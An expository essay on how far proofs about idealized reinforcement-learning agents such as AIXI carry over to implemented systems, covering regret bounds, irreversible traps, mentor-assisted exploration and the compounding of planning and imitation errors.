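# From Theorems about Idealized Learners to Guarantees about Implemented AI Systems

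## The gap between a theorem about an agent and a machine that runs

Some AI safety research consists of mathematical proofs about agents, which are systems that take actions and receive observations in return. A researcher specifies an agent and the kinds of world it might face, then proves that it will perform well, or that it will rarely cause a particular kind of harm. A guarantee is the proved conclusion together with its assumptions. Many of the agents in these proofs could not run on any computer, because they have unlimited time or weigh every possible hypothesis about the world exactly. Engineers who want a working system replace each ideal part with something that needs less computation, and the proof covers their system only if its assumptions still hold.

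### Two slot machines

Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical score called the reward. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls to spend on two slot machines. The right machine pays one coin on half of its pulls. The left one pays one coin on either 80% or 20% of its pulls, and the agent does not know which.

The machines are the environment, which is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, usually at random. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and returns probabilities for what the agent perceives next. A policy is a function that takes the history and returns the agent's next action, or the probability of each action. Examples of policies are "always pull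 right" and "pull left ten times, and stay there only if it paid at least six times".

The agent considers two hypotheses about the left machine, that it is generous and that it is stingy. Its prior is the weight it puts on each before seeing any data, say one half. If the first pull on the left pays out, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of a payout under that hypothesis, 0.8 for generous and 0.2 for stingy, and rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights, 0.8 for generous and 0.2 for stingy, are the posterior.

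Regret is the reward lost, over a stated time, compared with the best policy for the true environment. If the left machine is stingy, the best policy always pulls right and expects 500 coins, and each pull on the left costs 0.3 coins on average. The ten-pull policy therefore loses 3 coins on its test. It also has a 0.6% chance of seeing a lucky streak and playing the wrong machine for the other 990 pulls, which adds a little under 2 coins to the expected loss. A regret of 5 coins in 500 is small, but the chance of committing to the wrong machine is fixed, so over a longer run the expected loss grows in proportion to time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online exposition of the theory, describes a remedy, which is to play the machine with the best average so far and try the others occasionally, with a frequency that falls towards zero. The averages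 then approach the true payout rates, and the regret per pull falls towards zero whichever environment is real. A class of environments is learnable if some policy achieves this in all of them as the agent's time grows.

### Traps and missing hypotheses

Some classes of environments are not learnable. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives an example that goes back to Marcus Hutter, with two environments. In the first, an agent that goes left on its first move enters heaven and never suffers a loss again, while an agent that goes right enters hell and suffers the maximum loss on every later step. Hell is a trap, a state from which lost reward can never be recovered. In the second environment, the directions are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability *p* has an average regret of 1 − *p* in one environment and *p* in the other, so its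 regret is at least a half in at least one of them, however long the agent runs. The agent cannot learn from experience in time, because only the first move reveals which environment it is in, and that move is irreversible.

Theorems about regret usually assume that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't undo. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI safety, objects that jumping off a cliff, for example, is often irreversible. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, adds that without this assumption, even approximating the best policy under a given prior is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist. The problem is already this hard with a small number of hypotheses that involve no randomness.

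A learner can also fail because it is misspecified, meaning that the true environment is not among its hypotheses. The assumption that the true environment is among them is called realizability. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how badly a misspecified learner can do. On every turn, an agent chooses between a good action and a bad one, and observes a 0 or a 1 that its choice does not affect. All its hypotheses are slot-machine environments, where each observation is a fresh random draw. One possible policy plays the bad action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly, and the good action ever after. Random draws break the pattern almost at once (with a fair coin, the policy plays the bad action twice on average), so the regret is tiny under every hypothesis. But if the observations always alternate, which none of the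 hypotheses describes, the same policy plays the bad action forever.

The exposition concedes that this policy is contrived and that training might never produce it. But a proof of low regret within the class does not rule the policy out, and with a larger class the same problem arises for other patterns. Adding every environment with finitely many hidden states and no traps lets the agent represent the alternating pattern. A sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those that no square above 1 divides) also follows a fixed rule, but the agent will still treat it as nearly impossible.

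### AIXI

The standard idealized agent tries to escape misspecification by leaving out no hypothesis that a computer could run. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), joined a universal method of prediction, due to Ray Solomonoff, to the theory of optimal decisions, and the resulting agent later took the name AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step *k* of a life of *m* steps in one line:

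$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is the learning part. Each *q* is a program that represents one possible environment, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it on the agent's actions *a*. Only programs that reproduce every observation *o* and reward *r* so far stay in the sum. A program of length *n* bits has weight 2^−*n*, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The rest of the formula is the planning part. For each action, it averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, takes the best next action in each case, and repeats this until the end of the agent's lifetime.

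AIXI is optimal in a narrow sense. No other agent earns more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior, but other agents may do better in a particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Kosoy points out that AIXI satisfies no regret bound over the class of all computable environments, because some of them contain traps. The choice of universal computer also matters, because it determines which programs are short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI as a gold standard for a single learning agent, but also describes a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of its weight on environments that give no further reward once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. An agent with that prior never departs from the policy, so it never learns that doing so would not end its rewards.

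No program can compute AIXI. Its definition sums over every program, including those that never halt, and by Turing's halting theorem no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program halts. A function is limit computable, which is a weaker requirement, if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. Hutter still described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the standard version with an infinite horizon is not. One cause is that when two actions have exactly the same value, successive estimates can keep changing which one ranks first, so the program never settles. The other is the usual definition of long-run value, which conditions on the agent's surviving forever. An agent that uses a different definition of value and accepts any action within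 a small margin ε of the best is limit computable. AIXI can therefore be approximated in principle, but an answer that becomes right at an unknown time is of little use to someone who must act by a deadline.

### Performance and safety

Low regret is a performance guarantee, while a safety guarantee bounds the probability of a bad event. Neither implies the other. In the slot machine example, if each pull of the left machine also had a 1% chance of starting a fire, the reward would not reflect this because it counts only coins. If the left machine pays more, always pulling left has zero regret, but the probability of starting a fire over 1,000 pulls is above 99.99%. Always pulling right never starts a fire but forgoes 300 coins. Kosoy also described how safety can come without performance in an interview with Will Petillo, saying that an algorithm that does nothing is not dangerous but cannot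 defend anyone against a dangerous system that somebody else builds.

Penalizing the agent for fires helps only partly. If it has to discover the danger by experience, its ten-pull test alone has an almost 10% chance of starting a fire. AIXI has no special protection against this. In the same interview, Kosoy described it as the most powerful agent imaginable under its assumptions and as very far from safe, since everything depends on the goal it maximizes.

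### Why start from a proof

Kosoy argues that proving a design is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended, does not give absolute confidence but reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. Her argument does not depend on being able to run AIXI. Without a proof, one has to rely on a string of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. Somebody still has to check that the assumptions hold in the implementation, and she expects that work to draw on fields as far from computer science as physics and evolutionary biology. She also doubts that measurements can replace theory, because a trend measured on present systems may not hold when the scale or the algorithm changes.

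Judging by the record so far, engineers have little reason to wait for the theorems. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, say that modern AI has mostly developed without this theory, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which does not by itself provide a recipe for a combustion engine. Kosoy's argument does not require the theory to have driven progress, but it does require assumptions that are easier to check than the conclusion. People can check whether a program computes a given formula, but they mostly can't check whether the program's hypotheses include the real world. Kosoy herself thinks that no realistic agent's hypotheses will include it, and her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, is an attempt to prove things about agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part.

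### The chain of replacements

A working system departs from the ideal agent in several places, and each departure puts a different assumption at risk.

Many theorems concern the limit of infinite time, but a machine has limited time and may not run long enough to learn. Kosoy describes a terminal that gives the agent a reward for typing the right string of binary digits and sends it back to the start after a wrong one. Nothing in this environment is irreversible and an agent can certainly learn it, but finding a 20-digit password takes more than half a million attempts on average.

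An implemented agent has to approximate Bayesian inference, because nobody can run every hypothesis against all the data. A designer may keep only hypotheses that take little compute to simulate, which endangers realizability, or may compute the posterior roughly, in which case hypotheses may not have the weights Bayes' rule would give them. Rounding a hypothesis's weight down to zero rules it out permanently, because Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them. Large networks trained to predict text may be another such approximation. Genewein and colleagues argue that this kind of training could in principle approach Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

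With two actions and two possible observations per step, a plan for 20 steps has about a trillion branches, so a practical planner samples some of them and averages the results. It may therefore not pick the action that is best under its own model. If a disaster has a probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 60% chance that none of 500 sampled futures will include it. Hutter reports an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that uses a data-compression method instead of the mixture over all programs and a sampled search instead of a full one. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules.

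In an implemented agent, a trained network replaces the ideal policy. A proof about the policy applies to the agent only if the network behaves like the policy on the histories the agent will actually meet, including those absent from training. Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run worth of each action, provably finds the best policy in environments where the latest observation contains everything relevant. Leike noted in 2016 that nobody had proved that it converges when a neural network stores the estimates. By then, one such system, the deep Q-network, had reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games, which is good evidence about Atari games but doesn't prove that the method converges.

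Finally, the program may not match the algorithm in the theorem, because programmers make mistakes and computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Even if it does match, the proof may not apply, because almost all of this theory assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its chosen actions. Leike considers this assumption accurate for a chess program but often false for an agent in the real world, where the environment includes the computer the agent runs on. A proof that relies on the assumption does not cover a robot that can unplug itself or overwrite its own memory.

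## Limit theorems and finite-time regret bounds

Some guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite time, while others bound the agent's regret after any number of steps. Putting numbers into such a bound shows how long a machine would have to run before the guarantee becomes useful.

### Optimality in the limit

The value of a policy at some moment is the reward it can expect from then on, on a scale from 0 to 1. Later rewards count for less, and the usual rule is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor, such as 0.99, for each step of delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compared the value *V^π* of the agent's policy with *V\**, the best value that any policy could achieve from the same history *h*. They defined two kinds of asymptotic optimality:

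$$\text{strong:}\quad V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\qquad\qquad \text{weak:}\quad \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\to 0$$

The strong form requires the gap to vanish in every environment *μ* in a class. The weak form requires only the average gap to vanish, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under any computable discounting rule, no agent is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could run. Suppose that in one environment pressing "up" pays half a coin and pressing "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a full coin for every later press of "down". The agent never makes such a run,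 so it earns half of what it could.

Under geometric discounting, an agent can achieve the weak form by planning with the first listed environment that fits everything it has seen, and by exploring at random in bursts that become longer but rarer. No computer can run this agent. No computable deterministic agent achieves even the weak form, because an environment could run the agent's program and reward only the action the agent does not choose. If the discounting rule gives enough weight to the distant future, no agent can achieve it.

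The result about the strong form depends on defining a policy as a function that returns a single action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, report that a later agent, Inq, achieves the strong form in all computable environments under geometric discounting. Inq explores at random with a probability that falls towards zero, so its expected reward can approach the best possible even though it never completely stops exploring. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has a similar theorem for AIQI, an agent that learns the value of its actions without building a model of the environment. In the limit, AIQI comes within a small margin ε of the best value, provided its predictor gives some weight to every environment in the class.

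None of these results restricts what an agent does at any particular step. An agent that pulls the worse of two slot machines for its first trillion pulls, and only then starts to learn properly, can still be strongly optimal. An agent that pulls the worse machine on pulls 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal, although it makes 20 mistakes in the first million pulls. Both definitions also compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, not from the start. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent stuck in an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal, because no policy would do better from there. Regret includes this loss because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start. Leike proved that if an agent can always recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality makes its regret per step fall to zero.

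### Exploration and traps

Asymptotic optimality is thus a weaker requirement than low regret, but Cohen and colleagues proved that it is enough to doom an agent in a dangerous environment. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose that an agent there holds down a certain button for an hour on five occasions and never again. Another computable environment is identical until the button is held down for an hour a sixth time, after which all rewards are maximal. The agent has the same experiences in both, so it never makes the sixth attempt in either, and in the second environment it falls short of the best value forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action that a program can specify, for any finite length of time, infinitely often in every recognizable situation that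 keeps recurring.

Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to take some course of action that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. The chance of surviving 1,000 such attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and the number of attempts has no limit, so the agent is certain to destroy itself eventually. It can avoid this only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call that outcome incapacitation, because an agent that is free to act in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself. The same proof works for any other event the agent could bring about. For weakly optimal agents, the proof covers situations that keep taking up a fixed share of the time.

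This is also a limit theorem, so it puts no bound on when the destruction happens, and an operator might retire the machine first. The theorem applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer can avoid the conclusion by excluding the environments in which a sixth attempt brings reward forever, but must be right to exclude them.

One reply is that Bayes-optimality is a better target. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its expected reward under its prior, and it explores only when it expects exploration to increase that reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown time and 1 on every use afterwards, but the agent assigns a prior probability of one half to the risky action never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start has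 an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops exploring permanently. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, although the agent loses half of its possible reward if the risky action would have started giving rewards at step 101.

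How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior, and a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes fixing this by adding exploration through a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as though it were true, and then draws again. But the added exploration brings back the danger, since Cohen and colleagues show that the Thompson sampling agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated too.

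Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor must avoid taking dangerous actions but doesn't need to be able to recognize all of them. Mentee is still an idealized agent with an exact posterior, and its hypotheses must include both the true environment and the mentor's policy.

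### The UCRL2 bound

Most finite-time theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) analyses an algorithm called UCRL2 for MDPs with *S* states and *A* actions. Its regret bound depends on *S*, *A* and the diameter *D*, which is the average number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. An MDP with a trap has an infinite diameter, because no policy leads out of the trap.

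UCRL2 counts what has followed each action in each state and works out which MDPs are statistically plausible. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. If that MDP is close to the truth, the agent earns well, and if not, the new data help to rule it out. The algorithm computes a new policy each time it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every starting state and every number of steps *T* above 1:

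$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps}\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\,\log(T/\delta)}$$

The total regret grows roughly as the square root of time, so the average regret per step falls towards zero.

For an MDP with a diameter of 10, 100 states and 10 actions, and with δ at 5%, the factor in front of the root is 34 × 10 × 100, or 34,000. The bound on average regret falls below 0.1 only when *T* exceeds 340,000² × 10 × log(*T*/0.05), or about 4 × 10^13 steps. A simpler formula that Jaksch and colleagues derive from the theorem gives about 8 × 10^13. At 1,000 steps per second, 4 × 10^13 steps take about 1,300 years. For the first 11 years, the bound on average regret is above 1, which every policy satisfies because no reward exceeds 1.

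UCRL2 may learn much faster than this figure suggests, because the figure depends on how tight the proof is. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is some MDP in which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(*DSAT*). With 100 states and 10 actions, this lower bound applies only to diameters of at least 40. At a diameter of 40, it applies from 40,000 steps onward, and at 40,000 steps it rules out only an average regret below 0.015. For an MDP of that size, the upper bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 7 × 10^14 steps. The two theorems do not determine where between these figures the true learning time lies.

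Later work has narrowed the gap. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, proved a bound of order √(*D*Γ*SAT*) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claims a bound of order √(*DSAT*) for the algorithm UCRL-V. This bound matches the lower bound apart from constants and logarithms. With the same constants and logarithms as the 2010 theorem, it would reduce the number of steps in the example by a factor of 1,000, to about 4 × 10^10. At 1,000 steps per second, that would still take more than a year for an environment with only 100 states.

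These bounds guarantee nothing when the diameter is infinite, and a learner may be unable to tell whether it is. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example with a parameter ε. For any ε above zero, one action is best and leads to an average reward of 1, but the diameter is 1/ε, so success may take a very long time when ε is small. At ε = 0, the diameter is infinite and a different action is best, with an average reward of one half. An agent that keeps failing cannot distinguish a very small ε from zero. Without prior knowledge, no efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with time when the diameter is infinite.

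### Passwords and planning around traps

The UCRL2 bound grows with the number of states, which is enormous in any realistic environment. The number of bits needed to describe the environment can't simply replace it, because an environment with a short description can still be slow to learn. Kosoy's password terminal is an example. A program for a terminal with a 20-digit binary password consists of those 20 bits and a short fixed part. The diameter is also small, since an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 40 steps. But an agent that doesn't know the password needs about half a million attempts on average, or about ten million keystrokes, because each wrong attempt rules out only one string.

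Each extra digit adds one bit to the description and doubles the search. So no general regret bound can be polynomial in the description length and the diameter, even without traps. The UCRL2 bound still holds for the terminal because it grows with the number of states, and each of the roughly one million partly typed strings is a separate state.

Traps also make Bayes-optimality harder to compute, which weakens the case for it as the better target. According to Kosoy's *computational complexity of rl with traps*, if there are no traps and the prior is an explicit list of MDPs, an agent that uses Thompson sampling approaches Bayes-optimal performance in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If there are traps, the agent is nearly certain to fall into them eventually. No other efficient algorithm can be expected to approach Bayes-optimal performance in general either, because the problem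 is then NP-hard. This hardness result applies to any margin of error smaller than a constant divided by the number of hypotheses, so it does not rule out a rough approximation. It also concerns the hardest cases, so particular priors may be easier.

### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

The UCRL2 bound is a worst-case bound, so it holds in every MDP with the stated diameter and numbers of states and actions. Bayesian regret is the average regret over the environments in a prior, weighted by their probabilities. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret can differ from the one that minimizes Bayesian regret. In Hutter's heaven and hell example, suppose the prior gives a 99% probability that heaven is on the left. Going left has a Bayesian regret of 0.01 per step, but a regret of 1 per step if heaven is on the right. Tossing a fair coin minimizes worst-case regret at 0.5 per step, but its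 Bayesian regret is also 0.5.

A worst-case bound covers an operator's single machine in its own environment, as long as that environment belongs to the class, but it involves numbers like 10^13. A Bayesian bound is more useful to a company that deploys thousands of machines in environments that actually vary as the prior describes, since it limits their average loss. It gives much less assurance about a single environment. Because expected regret is never negative, its value in an environment with prior weight *w* is at most the Bayesian regret divided by *w*. If heaven is on the right, this limit is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is no restriction at all. Under a prior like AIXI's, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^−100, so even a tiny Bayesian regret is compatible with any behaviour in it.

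### Finite-time results for environments with traps

Some results from 2025 and 2026 give finite-time regret bounds for environments with traps, mostly by giving the agent a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies MDPs with infinitely many states, where the agent can ask at any step what the mentor would do. The agent mostly follows an algorithm that works well when nothing is irreversible, and asks for help when the current state is unlike those it knows. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance and asks less and less often. Earlier regret bounds of this kind, including one by Kosoy from 2019, assumed a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about each one.

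Plaut and colleagues criticize asymptotic optimality for counting an agent in hell as a success. Their definition of regret compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state but acts independently, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap that the mentor avoids. They have to assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and their regret bound weakens quickly as states become more complicated. If *n* numbers describe a state, the bound after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2). Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step falls below 0.1 after 10^4 steps for *n* = 1, but only after 10^22 steps for *n* = 10.

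*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a cautious agent can learn when to act, and its expected regret per step falls to zero. If every input is far from anything the agent has seen, there is no safe way to explore, and Plaut proves that no algorithm can make expected regret per step fall to zero.

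Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to general environments and a version of AIXI. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1, and also at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*. On all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, it does at least about as well as its best mentor. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so the agent could fall into a trap and still meet this guarantee. The paper therefore adds a safety theorem, under which the agent's own choices never trigger a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it.

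Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, *L* = 10, there is a single mentor, and the environment has a prior weight of 2^−100. Their explicit bound then guarantees a typical (root-mean-square) shortfall against the mentor below 0.1 only after about 7 × 10^19 steps. The mentor also remains heavily involved for a long time, because each random handover lasts for hundreds of steps under the theorem's schedule. Random handovers alone give the mentor control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion, and 4% around step one trillion.

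## How approximation error adds up in planning and imitation

The algorithms behind the regret bounds compute their plans exactly. A working system plans with a slightly wrong model, uses slightly wrong estimates of how good each state is, or copies an expert imperfectly. Theorems bound the resulting loss by the approximation error times a multiplier. The guarantee degrades gracefully, since a small enough error weakens it only a little, but if the multiplier is large, the error has to be tiny to keep the loss small.

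### Planning with a slightly wrong model

In an MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the value of a policy here means its expected discounted sum of rewards, which is at most 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. Researchers also call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, because with γ = 0.99, for example, rewards much more than 100 steps away add little to the value.

Suppose that a model predicts rewards correctly but at every step puts a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Let Δ be the largest such gap in any state. Over one step, the misplaced probability costs at most γε/(1−γ), because no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ). Wherever the agent lands, the model's value for that state is itself wrong by at most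 Δ, which adds γΔ. Therefore

$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The gap can grow with the square of the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 99, and the largest possible gap is 100. Errors in predicted rewards have a much smaller effect, since an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the value by at most 1.

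Part of the 99 is an artifact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which shrinks by at most 1% per step and never falls below zero. This gives a bound of 49.7. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because one example reaches it exactly. In that example, the agent in reality stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives 0 forever. An agent that chooses its policy by planning in the model can lose up to twice this bound, which is almost all the available reward.

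To keep the gap below 10, the model may misplace only about 0.11% of the probability per step. Shortening the horizon is often easier. With γ = 0.9, even the original lemma limits the gap from a 1% error to 0.9 out of a possible 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the quadratic growth as the reason some systems simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

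### Acting on approximate values

Many agents estimate the value of each state under the best policy and then act greedily, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the agent may overrate its chosen action by γε and underrate the best one by γε, so it loses at most 2γε on a single choice. It can lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ). Singh and Yee proved this bound in 1994.

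For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98 out of 100, but an error of 0.01 is only a ten-thousandth of that scale. If the estimates are wrong by 1% of the scale, ε is 1 and the bound is 198. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this result, a 198% loss from a 1% error, as pessimistic but finite. However, no agent can lose more than 100 in this setting, so a bound of 198 gives no information about the loss.

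The estimates usually come from value iteration. The agent starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the reward plus the discounted next-state estimate for the best available action. Each exact round multiplies the error by at most γ. If every round also introduces a new error of up to ε, the total error approaches at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ... = ε/(1−γ). Substituting this into Singh and Yee's bound gives a loss of at most 2γε/(1−γ)², a result that goes back to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 per round, the bound is again 198.

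In this case, the large loss can actually occur and is not an artifact of the proof. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) describes a chain of states in which each state leads to the one below without penalty. Only the top state offers a choice, between moving down without penalty and staying with one. In each round, the estimate for one state is too low by 0.01. This is always the state just above the previous error, so the errors accumulate up the chain. With about 1,000 states, moving down from the top eventually looks as bad as staying, which carries a penalty of 0.99. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way stays at the top forever, for a total discounted loss of 99.

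Scherrer also found a simple remedy, which is for the agent to cycle through the policies from earlier rounds instead of using only the final one. In the example, cycling through the last 100 policies reduces the bound from 198 to about 3.1, and cycling through all of them reduces it to nearly 1.98. The errors are the same as before, so the multiplier depends on how the agent uses its estimates as well as on the environment.

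### Copying an expert

An agent that learns by imitation receives no rewards and copies an expert, which may be a person or a slower AI system that its designers consider safe. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the designer records the expert's actions and trains a network to predict them. Suppose a network trained this way to drive chooses wrongly in 1% of the states the expert visits, on a trip of *T* = 100 steps. One wrong turn may take it to a road the expert never drove on. If every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

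In general, if each step costs at most 1, a clone with error rate ε can cost up to *T*²ε more than the expert over *T* steps, because it has *T* opportunities for a first mistake and each mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. In the example, the bound is 100, the cost of the whole trip. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost does grow as *T*²ε in some tasks, and propose an algorithm called DAgger. After an initial round of cloning, the learner takes control, and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats.

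We can see why this helps by starting with the expert in control for the whole trip and handing over to the learner one step at a time. A handover changes the total cost only if the two disagree in the state the learner has reached, and then it adds at most *u*, the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with probability ε on its own states, the *T* handovers add at most *uT*ε. This argument does not apply to cloning, which controls the error only on the expert's states. With *u* = 1, the bound falls from 100 to 1, apart from a constant that comes from running DAgger for a limited number of rounds. But if one wrong action can lead into a trap, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows quadratically with *T*.

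DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can sometimes avoid the quadratic penalty without one. They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers already use this loss for language models. The proof concerns the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. Until the first disagreement both visit the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. A clone that rarely disagrees on the recorded episodes therefore rarely disagrees on its own. With *n* demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

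$$\text{loss compared with the expert}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *R* is the largest total reward in an episode. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows only linearly with the length of the task. This result requires that the expert be deterministic and among the candidate policies, and that the clone use the same parameters at every step. Without shared parameters, the logarithm can also grow with *T*, which restores the quadratic growth. If the expert is not deterministic, the number of demonstrations may have to grow as *T*² in the worst case. Even when all the conditions hold, the bound for a network with a million 16-bit parameters and *T* = 100 falls below 10 only after about 900 million demonstrations. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, however, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with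 episode length.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers noisy experts, where the learner sees a corrupted version of the policy it should copy. Learning from recordings alone then depends exponentially on the length of the task. Querying the expert during training makes the dependence polynomial, and in some cases removes it.

Continuous actions cause a separate problem. A network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so a proof that counts exact matches does not apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Each has an expert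 who keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but would not imitate either expert. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) has a theorem in which the error can compound as 2^*T* over *T* steps. At that rate, an error of one millionth exceeds 1 after 20 steps.

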